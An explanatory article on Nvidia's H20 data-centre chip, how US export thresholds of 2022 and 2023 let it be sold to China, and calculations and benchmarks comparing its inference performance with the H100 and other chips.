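# The Nvidia H20 and the debate over selling inference chips to China

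## What the H20 is and why its sale is disputed

The H20 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence that Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, like the H100, which US rules keep out of China. To get the H20 under the limits, Nvidia cut its computing speed to about a seventh of the H100's. The rules did not limit memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, and the H20's is slightly higher than the H100's. This makes the H20 rather good for running existing AI models, though poor for building new ones.

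### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion of them. Training means computing those weights from data. The developer's machines run text through the model, compare its guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows, adjust the weights slightly to improve the guess, and repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later in training, developers often have the model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the weights again, a method called reinforcement learning. Training takes a great many chips working together for a long time. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

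Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. Every chatbot reply is inference, and so is every step an AI agent takes through a programming task. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs grow with the number of users and the length of the answers. Answers have become much longer since developers began building models that reason at length before they reply. Inference is also part of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model generates attempts and the developer scores them.

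### Computing speed and memory bandwidth

Computing speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second. Engineers call an operation on decimal numbers a FLOP and write the speed as FLOP/s. AI chips can do hundreds of trillions of these operations per second, and usually twice as many with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers. The US rules use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies the speed by the bit length so that both formats give the same score.

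Memory bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s), matters because a processor can hold only a small part of a large model at a time and must stream in the rest from memory as needed. AI chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron were making HBM in August 2025, according to Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND who discussed the H20 on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Heim attributed the H20's advantage over the H100 to its having six stacks instead of five. Each stack provides 16 gigabytes (GB) and about 0.67 TB/s on both chips, so the extra stack accounts for the whole difference in memory capacity and bandwidth.

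An example shows how one chip can be strong at inference and weak at training. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, which just fits on either chip. To generate the next token for a single user, the chip has to read every weight once and do about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. On the H20, at 4.0 TB/s, the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes less than 0.5 milliseconds. On the H100, at 3.35 TB/s, the reading takes about 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. The H100's processors spend nearly all of that time waiting for data, so their extra speed makes almost no difference. At best, the H20 generates about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48.

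In training, the text already exists, so the chip can push thousands of tokens through the model together and use each weight for all of them once it has fetched it. With 10,000 tokens the reading still takes about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes 4.7 seconds on the H20 and 0.7 on the H100. Working out how to adjust the weights adds roughly twice as much arithmetic again, and the H100 stays nearly seven times faster throughout. (These sums assume peak speeds and a single chip. Real training runs need far more memory than one chip has, and the links between chips then matter too.)

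*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), a paper on tuning the systems that run language models, compares how many operations each chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. The H20 can do about 74 and the H100 about 590. On those figures, the two chips are equally fast on work that needs roughly 88 operations per byte. The H20 is faster below that level, and the H100 is much faster well above it.

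*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, also says that computing speed usually limits training and memory bandwidth often limits inference. This is only a tendency. McGuire points out that training needs high bandwidth as well as high speed. Inference includes a stage that resembles training, because the model reads the user's whole prompt at once before it starts to answer. The model's design matters too. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), another Huawei paper, calculates that a memory-saving technique from DeepSeek raises the operations per byte in one part of the model from 1 to about 242, enough to make computing speed the bottleneck there on many chips.

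### The H20 beside its rivals

Four of the five chips below are Nvidia chips from the Hopper generation. The fifth, the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei, is the one US officials most often cite as the H20's competitor.

| Chip | Computing speed, 16-bit / 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM) | 989 / 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | No, under the rules of October 2022 |
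| H800 | 989 / 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 / 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Yes, from early 2024; only with a US licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 / 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | No, until a US policy change announced in December 2025; case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Ascend 910C | about 707–758 / about 1,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Huawei sells it at home |

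Published figures for these chips vary. Nvidia's H100 page gives the bandwidth as 3 TB/s in its running text and 3.35 TB/s in its specification table. The table is more reliable, and its figure is for the SXM version, which goes into large servers. A second version, the H100 NVL, reaches 3.9 TB/s, slightly less than the H20. The same page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM chip, but that figure applies when the chip can skip half the work because many of the values are zero. The comparison above uses the ordinary "dense" speed, which is half as high.

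The H20's specifications are harder to confirm because Nvidia does not seem to have put a data sheet online. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer, 12150073, could find specifications only on unofficial sites and was told to try the sales team. The memory figures and 8-bit speed given here come from Liu, and the 16-bit speed comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The figures look sound, because Liu measured 81% of the stated bandwidth and 89% of the stated 8-bit speed on a working cluster of 16 H20s, and chips seldom reach their peak figures in practice.

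The H800 matches the H100 in every technical column. Nvidia built it for China after the 2022 rules and reduced other features, of which the most important for AI work was the speed of the links between chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory. It has 20% more memory bandwidth than the H20 and nearly seven times the computing speed, which is why permission to sell it was a much bigger concession.

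The figures for Huawei's 910C are the least certain. The chip combines two processor dies in one package. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each die, or 758 trillion for the pair. Liao and colleagues reached 614 trillion in a test and call that 86.8% of the maximum, which implies a peak of about 707 trillion. The 8-bit figure follows from the throughput tables in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The memory figures are more certain, because Liao and colleagues and *SMC-AI* (2026), a physics paper whose simulations ran on the Ascend, both list 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s. By these figures, the 910C has about five times the H20's computing speed and a fifth less bandwidth. It may perform worse in practice. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers got about 60% of an H100's performance from the 910C, while the peak speeds would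 suggest 70% or more.

### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. It decides which products need a licence to be shipped to a given country, and it grants or refuses those licences. BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. It said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military uses. BIS tightened the rules a year later, and in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) it again gave China's military modernisation as the reason.

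Military use does not settle whether the controls should cover inference, since an army would want to run models as well as train them. McGuire describes the goal as hindering China's ability "to develop or run AI models at scale", which covers both training and inference. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said on ChinaTalk that some people see the goal more narrowly, as stopping China from training high-end models, and that they will focus on computing speed. Someone who wants to limit inference will look harder at memory bandwidth. The H20 has low computing speed but high memory bandwidth, so a judgement about the chip depends heavily on which goal one has in mind.

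### From 2022 to 2026

Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until the rules of October 2023 restricted it too. A few months later the company brought out the H20, which it sold in China throughout 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, which halted sales. The administration reversed its position in July, and in August President Trump described a deal in which Nvidia would pay the government 15% in return for permission to sell. From that summer the Chinese government discouraged its own companies from buying the chip. Attention shifted to the stronger H200 in December 2025, when Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The US government began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026 and later approved ten Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips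 to China* (2026), but the Chinese government restricted imports, and by November around 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October, was no longer shipping them, and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, so the halt appears to cover it.

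### The dispute

Opponents of the sale argue that a country's strength in AI now depends in large part on running models, that the H20 does this very well, and that Nvidia could sell China several times as many chips as Huawei can make. Supporters reply that the H20 is too slow to train leading models, and that selling it takes customers from Huawei and keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. Both camps want the United States to stay ahead, as Miller observed, but they disagree about whether to withhold chips or sell them.

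## How the export thresholds let the H20 through

Nvidia's H800 fell just outside the export thresholds of October 2022, and its H20 fell just outside those of October 2023. Because the two rules measured different things, the H20 computes more slowly than the H800 but has faster connections to other chips.

### The 2022 test and the H800

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. First, its computing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second meets this threshold. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, counting both directions.

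The 600 GB/s limit covered traffic "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories". HBM is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off, so the speed at which a processor read from its own HBM did not count toward the limit.

The H100 easily met both conditions, with a speed score of about 15,800 and links of 900 GB/s. But a chip that failed either one could still be exported, so Nvidia made a version with slower links, the H800, which it announced in March 2023. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were soon using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. DeepSeek used it too, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by its engineers, reports that NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in the same server, ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers,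 which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models.

Slow links are a handicap in training because the chips have to keep exchanging results. To compensate, DeepSeek put eight fast network cards in each server to carry more of the traffic between servers. In training it avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within each layer of a model across several chips and requires a great deal of communication. It also scheduled the work so that chips could send data while calculating. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model this way in under two months on 2,048 H800s.

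The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to see the gap as a mistake. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were. The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023. But the government told Nvidia on 23 October to stop exporting the H800 immediately, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that published a detailed case against H20 exports in April 2025.

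### The 2023 formulas

The new rule dropped the connection test. The thresholds for advanced chips contain no such test, and the National Law Review also reported that BIS had removed it. BIS's document is confusing on this point, because BIS replied to a commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate as a parameter.

Dropping the test made the rule stricter. A chip had previously needed both high speed and fast links to fall under the control, and now speed could be enough by itself. BIS then added a second measure, which relates the speed to the size of the chip. The two formulas are:

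TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

TPP stands for total processing performance. A multiply-accumulate operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. The formula has a 2 in it because data sheets usually count this as two operations, so TPP is usually the data-sheet speed times the bit length. If a chip scores differently with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, the higher score counts. The speed must be the dense speed, which gives no credit for skipping zeros. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The die area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips.

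BIS added density limits to stop buyers from getting around the limit on single chips by ordering more, smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the H100 design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and four together would match an H100. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at the H100's 19.4, more than three times the strictest density limit.

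### The H20 against each line

The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which multiplied by 8 gives a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia's Hopper die measures about 814 square millimetres, so the chip's performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of about 19.4.

The rule had four tests for data-centre chips, grouped in two tiers. Exporting an upper-tier chip to China required a licence, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. An exporter could ship a lower-tier chip under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, but had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to decide whether to object.

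| Test | Consequence for sales to China | H20 (TPP 2,368; density 2.9) | H100 (TPP about 15,800; density 19.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Outside, at about half the limit | Inside |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Outside, because its density is about half the limit | Inside |
| TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS | Outside, because its TPP is 32 too low | Already in the upper tier |
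| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS | Outside, because its density is 9% too low | Already in the upper tier |

The H20 comes closest to the TPP threshold of 2,400. Its density is well inside the range for that test, so it is exempt only because its TPP is 1.3% too low. A TPP of 2,400 equals 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the H20 does 296 trillion. Nvidia is unlikely to have arrived at that number by accident.

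The density line at 3.2 leaves a little more room, since a chip with a die of 814 square millimetres would reach it at a TPP of about 2,600. Running a full-sized Hopper die at a seventh of the H100's speed wastes silicon, but it keeps the density low. If Nvidia had got the same speed from a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have passed 3.2 and the exporter would have had to notify BIS.

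The H20 thus fell just below the notification tier and far below the level at which BIS would normally refuse a licence. If the chip had performed a few trillion more operations per second, Nvidia might still have sold it, but only after giving the government a chance to object to each buyer's order. Because the H20 was below all four thresholds, Nvidia needed no such permission. However, a separate BIS rule barred exporters from supplying even chips below the thresholds for supercomputers in China.

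### What the formulas left out

Neither formula includes memory bandwidth or capacity, so a chip with the H20's processing speed and die size but twice its memory bandwidth would have had the same TPP and performance density. After 2023, the speed of the links between chips made no difference either.

Nvidia kept the H20's memory size, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed high. The chip beats the H100 on the first two, and according to IFP, its NVLink connections run at up to 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. Slower links had made the H800 exportable under the 2022 rule, but they didn't help a chip qualify under the new one.

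In memory and connections, then, the second China chip was better than the first, although it was far slower.

### The 2024 control on memory

BIS restricted memory bandwidth in December 2024, but only for memory sold by itself. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports that the new control covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Modern HBM easily exceeds that threshold. Each of the H20's six stacks delivers about 670 GB/s, so a stack would have to cover more than 330 square millimetres, about two-fifths of the area of the processor die, to stay under it, and real stacks are much smaller.

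The export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) did not apply to HBM already mounted on a chip. A Chinese company that could no longer freely buy six stacks of HBM could therefore still buy an H20 with six stacks attached.

This is less odd than it sounds if the purpose was to hold back Chinese chipmakers. Huawei needs HBM for its own AI processors, and those have no US speed limit built in. IFP points out that once memory is permanently attached to an Nvidia chip, nobody can take it off and use it on a Chinese one. An H20 therefore does nothing for Huawei's supply of parts. It does give its buyer a working processor with a lot of memory bandwidth, which was the other thing the government might have worried about. (The control also came late for its apparent purpose. News of the plan had leaked almost six months earlier, and IFP reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth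 of HBM.)

### Choice or oversight

Whether BIS meant to leave inference chips alone is a matter of dispute, and its published reasons point both ways.

There is good evidence that BIS aimed the 2023 thresholds at training. It introduced them under a heading about ensuring control of chips "for AI training", and it justified the lower tier by saying that a buyer with enough resources could train large AI systems on chips in that tier. It also asked companies how to refine the limits to cover only chips that raised concerns about large-scale training.

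BIS also invited proposals for exempting even very fast chips, provided they could not work together in large numbers. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely among themselves but could communicate outside the group at no more than 1 GB/s. Such a group would be of little use for training a frontier model but very useful for running one. BIS only asked for comments and never promised an exemption, but it would hardly have suggested this one if it had been trying to keep inference capacity out of China.

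BIS's wish to limit commercial damage supports the same reading. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, told companies in October 2022 that the agency had "scoped these measures narrowly" to reduce the effect on trade. Her briefing, published as *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), also described the chip restrictions as applying only to the most advanced chips of the day. On this reading, BIS knew that slower chips could run models and accepted this to keep the rule limited.

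One reason to think BIS left out memory bandwidth by oversight is that the harms it wanted to prevent all involve running models. Kendler listed faster military decisions, electronic warfare, signal jamming, facial recognition and disinformation campaigns. The 2023 rule also cites China's "development and deployment" of AI models as a reason for the controls. If BIS wanted to limit deployment too, a threshold that left out memory bandwidth was poorly suited to doing so.

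IFP attributes the gap to timing. When BIS wrote the rules, inference played only a small part in developing frontier models. It became much more important with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, released in September 2024 and January 2025. This is a fair but incomplete defence of the officials who drafted the 2023 thresholds, because inference was already a large business by then. In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put inference at 40% of the use of the company's chips, a figure IFP cites.

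BIS also knew that HBM is a sign of a serious AI chip. In the 2023 rule, it warned chip factories that if a Chinese company orders a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, they should suspect that the chip needs a licence. But BIS did not use the memory's speed to decide which chips to restrict.

Separating October 2023 from later events makes the two readings easier to reconcile. In October 2023, BIS seems to have deliberately targeted training and underestimated how much inference would matter. It learned about the H20 quickly, or could have. On 9 November 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis called the H20 faster than the H100 in a headline. BIS had promised in the rule to review its technical limits regularly, yet the H20 stayed free of any general licence requirement until April 2025. In December 2024 BIS even had a bandwidth measure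 written, but it exempted the memory on finished chips. By then BIS seems to have known about the gap and either chosen to leave it open or failed to make a decision.

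## What the H20 does well and badly when running models

The export rules ignored memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 plenty of it while cutting most of the computing speed. How well the chip runs models depends on the length of prompts and answers and on how many requests it handles at once. The H20 can be slightly faster than the H100 when generating a long answer for one person, but the H100 seems to do about three times as much work on a busy service.

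### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. Computing speed usually limits this stage, as it does training, and the H100 can be nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

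The two stages share a store of intermediate results, the KV cache. For every token it reads or writes, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which later tokens refer back to. Keeping them saves the chip from computing them again, but they take up memory, and the chip rereads them for each new token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of the cache for one request as:

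2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

For Meta's Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers, this comes to 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000.

Operators usually process requests in batches, and the number of requests in a batch is the batch size. At each step, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. Batching therefore reduces the amount of weight data read per request, but not the amount of cache data, because each request has its own cache.

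Whether bandwidth or computing speed limits a job depends on how many operations it needs for each byte it reads. The dividing line is the chip's ridge point:

Ridge point = peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth

A chip's ridge point is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. With 8-bit numbers, that is 296 ÷ 4.0, or 74 operations per byte, for the H20, and 1,979 ÷ 3.35, or about 590, for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits workloads below the ridge point, and processor speed limits those above it. Decoding for one user takes about two operations per byte, far below both chips' ridge points, while prefill of a long prompt takes thousands.

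### Where "20% faster than the H100" comes from

The claim that one of Nvidia's new chips was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference" dates from 9 November 2023, when it appeared in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). Nvidia had samples by then but had not started mass production, so the figure was probably calculated rather than measured. In the trade press, Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs* soon reported that the analysts had "found" it, which made it sound like a measurement. The claim later appeared in the policy debate, where Somala's *Ban the H20* credits the H20 with 20% more tokens per second at its peak and 25% less delay between tokens "at low batch sizes".

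The 20% figure is easy to reproduce. With a model of 70 billion 8-bit weights and one user, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds per token and the H100 about 21, which makes the H20 1.2 times as fast. Whatever the model's size, the speedup equals the ratio of the chips' memory bandwidths, because the H20 has six stacks of memory and the H100 has five.

The same calculation does not support Somala's figure of a 25% shorter delay. A chip that generates 20% more tokens per second takes 17% less time per token. Cutting that time by 25% would require a third more tokens per second, which is more than the extra bandwidth allows.

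Even the 20% is an upper limit, because chips often use only part of their bandwidth in decode. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, not including the H20, with one request at a time. An H100 running Qwen-2.5-7B reached only 27% of the speed its bandwidth would allow, while the L4, a much slower chip, reached 81%. One cause is that the server's main processor has to launch many small jobs on the chip for every token, and faster memory does not shorten the time this takes. When Chen replaced the separate launches with one prerecorded sequence, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%.

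In Chen's tests with 2,048 tokens of context, the H100 was only 20% to 54% faster than the older A100, depending on the model, even though it has 64% more memory bandwidth. If everything except the memory reads took as long on an H20 as on Chen's H100, the H20 would have been less than 5% faster than the H100 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

Larger models read more data per token, so the fixed overheads should matter less. But *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in decode, reports that four H100s running a 70-billion-weight Llama model for 32 requests used only 32% of their peak bandwidth. The H20's lead in decode is therefore probably smaller in use than in its specifications.

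### More users at once

With 8-bit weights, each request in a batch adds two operations for every byte of weights the chip reads. The H20 therefore reaches its ridge point of 74 operations per byte at 37 requests, while the H100 reaches its own at about 295 requests. The table applies this to the 70-billion-weight model, assuming peak speeds and counting only the weights.

| Requests in the batch | H20, tokens per second in total | H100, tokens per second in total | Comparison |
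|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | H20 ahead by 20% |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 | H20 ahead by 20% |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 | Level |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 | H100 ahead by 45% |
| 128 | 2,110 | 6,130 | H100 2.9 times as fast |
| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 | H100 6.7 times as fast |

The H20's total output per second stops rising beyond 37 simultaneous requests, so each additional request slows down all the others. At 128 requests, each one gets about 17 tokens a second on the H20 and 48 on the H100.

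The KV cache complicates this in the H20's favour. After loading 70 GB of weights, an H20 has 26 GB left and an H100 has 10 GB. At 1.3 GB per request, the H20 has room for about 19 requests of 4,000 tokens and the H100 for 7, both far below 37. In this narrow case, the H20 would produce more than two and a half times as many tokens as the H100, more because of its larger memory than its bandwidth.

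Operators avoid the problem by spreading a model over several chips. With either chip, an eight-chip server can hold one copy of the weights and more than 400 such requests, and computing speed matters a great deal with that many requests. For contexts of 4,000 tokens, reading the caches raises the number of requests at which computing speed limits the H20 from 37 to roughly 100.

### A calculation for DeepSeek on 16 H20s

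DeepSeek's large models behave differently because they are mixtures of experts. Most of their weights sit in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Liu analysed a model in the style of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. In each layer with experts, a token goes to 8 of the 256 experts.

Different requests use different experts, and Liu estimates that 64 requests together use about 87% of them. The chips therefore have to read most of the model at every step, while doing only a small part of the arithmetic needed by a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. This raises the batch size at which computing speed becomes the limit from 37 to about 670. Attention, the part of the model that looks back over earlier tokens, adds enough arithmetic to lower that figure to about 225 with contexts of 8,192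 tokens.

Liu compared ways of dividing the model among 16 H20s in two servers. The times below are for one decode step with 64 requests. The lower figure applies if the chips read, compute and communicate at the same time, and the higher one if they do these things one after another.

| Layout | Time per step | Most requests that fit in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer split across all 16 chips | 19.7–31.6 ms | about 70 |
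| The same, with sparse attention | 12.8–23.2 ms | about 70 |
| Experts spread over the chips, each chip handling attention for its own requests | 15.3–28.9 ms | about 644 |

Splitting every layer across all 16 chips runs out of memory early because DeepSeek's compact cache does not divide neatly, so each chip holds a full copy. If each chip instead keeps only the caches of its own requests, nine times as many requests fit in memory, but a lone user could get at most 85 tokens a second instead of 205.

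Liu concludes that the H20's computing speed can never become the bottleneck in decode because memory fills up first. This holds for the layout with room for 70 requests, but not for the one with room for 644, where computing speed would become the bottleneck at 225 requests, long before memory ran out.

Liu estimates that 16 H20s would need at least 256 milliseconds to process an 8,192-token prompt (the prefill stage), while 16 H100s would need at least 38. Both estimates assume that the chips reach half their peak speed, and both exclude attention.

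All of these figures are calculated bounds. Liu measured the links between the chips on a real cluster but took the memory and computing speeds from specifications, and had not yet run benchmarks to test the results. Using measured speeds throughout makes the calculated decode times 15–24% longer.

### Measured speeds

The best measurements come from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs H20s at very large scale. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company serves DeepSeek-R1 with SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Each copy of the model uses 16 H20s for decoding, in the layout that spreads the experts. Two more servers, with eight H20s each, handle prefill, so half the chips are doing work that the H20 does badly.

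Ant Group sells three levels of service, which differ in how long a user may wait for each token:

| Limit on time per token | Requests per chip | Output per chip, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 12 | 423 |
| 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| 70 ms | 48 | 714 |

Going from 32 requests to 48 adds half as many users again and only 6% more output. The chip is close to its ceiling by then, and 32 requests per chip is 512 across the 16, well past Liu's 225. (Ant Group's prompts were half as long as those in Liu's calculation, which should push the limit up somewhat.)

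A second test by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their system uses speculative decoding, in which a small, fast component drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. This adds computation to reduce memory reads, so it helps only when the processors have spare capacity. Longer drafts raised output from 43 to 52 tokens a second with one request per chip, but cut it from 675 to 554 with 32 requests.

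LMSYS, a research organisation that works on SGLang, published figures for H100s running DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). Its later post, *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), covers chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation.

| Chip | Prompt length | Prefill per chip, tokens per second | Decode per chip, tokens per second |
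|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,096 | about 2,060 | about 710 |
| H100 | about 4,000 | about 6,290 | about 2,170 |
| GB200 | 2,000 | 26,156 | 13,386 |

The H100 is about three times as fast as the H20 in both stages. The comparison is imperfect because the H100s ran in a larger cluster of 96 chips, which the operators had tuned for total output, with around 100 milliseconds between tokens. The H100 decode figure also relies on simulated speculative decoding. Still, a threefold gap in decode makes it hard to argue that the H20 is the better inference chip for a large service.

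The gap in prefill is narrower than the specifications suggest. Ant Group's H20s ran at about half their peak computing speed and the H100s at less than a quarter, counting two operations for each of the 37 billion weights a token uses. Faster processors probably lose more of their time to communication and unevenly loaded experts. Liu's ratio of nearly seven would hold only if both chips reached the same share of their peak speed, so it may overstate how much prefill speed an operator would lose by using H20s.

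LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) has the newest figures, from Ant Group's work on a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Ant Group now uses two versions of the H20, the original with 96 GB of memory for prefill and a newer one with 141 GB for decode. The newer version also has faster memory, with a bandwidth of about 4.8 TB/s, level with the H200. That figure is calculated from the Blackwell B300's bandwidth, which is 8 TB/s, or 1.67 times as high.

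For a single user, a server with eight 141 GB H20s generated up to 271 tokens a second, compared with 383.7 reported for B300s. The B300s were 1.42 times as fast, although the B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak computing speed in the number formats used. Speculative decoding accounts for much of the H20's result. It raised the speed of a two-server setup from about 38 tokens a second to between 148 and 174, though that setup was about a third slower than the single server at most prompt lengths.

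The same post shows that the advantage fades quickly as load increases. On 16 chips with 4,000-token prompts, each chip generated 584 tokens a second for 16 requests and 760 for 32, so doubling the requests increased output by 30%. Prefill was tolerable for short prompts and slow for very long ones. Sixteen H20s processed 8,000 tokens in 0.9 seconds, and 32 H20s took 44 seconds to process a million.

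### Giving prefill to another chip

Since the H20 is decent at decode and poor at prefill, the obvious remedy is to use a different chip for prefill. Ant Group already runs the two stages on separate machines, but all of them are H20s. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) lists several designs that mix chips, including Splitwise, which runs prefill on H100s and decode on older A100s, and Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that uses cheaper memory instead of HBM.

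The difficulty is moving the KV cache from one machine to the other. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast a server with eight H200s produces cache while reading 32,000-token prompts. With MiniMax-M2.5, a model that uses full attention in every layer, the rate was about 60 gigabits per second, too much for an ordinary connection between data centres. With MiMo-V2-Flash, which uses full attention in only one layer out of six, it was under 5.

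Smaller caches allow the stages to run in different places. The Moonshot system sends long prompts to a cluster of chips chosen for computing speed, then sends the cache to a second cluster, which generates the answer. In a test with a trillion-weight model, it handled 54% more traffic than a system with one type of chip. At equal cost the gain was about 15%, so most of the improvement came from spending more on hardware.

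The H20 would fit the decode side of such a system well. A Chinese company with a limited stock of faster chips could reserve them for processing long prompts and use H20s to generate the answers, which makes the H20 worth more to that company than its results alone suggest.

### A better chip for the same job

Export thresholds determined the H20's balance of speed and memory, which is not necessarily what a designer of inference chips would choose. In *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model called ForeSight that predicts how a chip would perform with different parts. They used it to search 180 variations on the H20 for the best value in serving Llama-3.1-8B to 64 users, each with a 2,048-token prompt and an answer of the same length.

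The H20 has 78 processor blocks (streaming multiprocessors) and six stacks of memory. The winning design has 104 blocks, four stacks and a much smaller on-chip cache. ForeSight predicts that this design would deliver 1.33 times the H20's output at 0.747 times the cost, or 1.78 times the output per dollar. In designs with up to 102 blocks, removing two of the six stacks lowered output by less than 2%.

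A third of the H20's bandwidth is therefore nearly useless for this workload, which fits the earlier arithmetic. The study used 16-bit numbers, which halve both the H20's ridge point and the operations per byte, so the limit for a dense model is still about 37 requests, well below 64.

ForeSight predicted the total running time to within 3% on a real H20 with some of its blocks switched off. But nobody has built the winning design, the cost estimate covers only the processor die and the memory, and the small model and fairly short contexts tested put little demand on memory. A larger model or longer contexts could easily make the extra memory stacks worthwhile.

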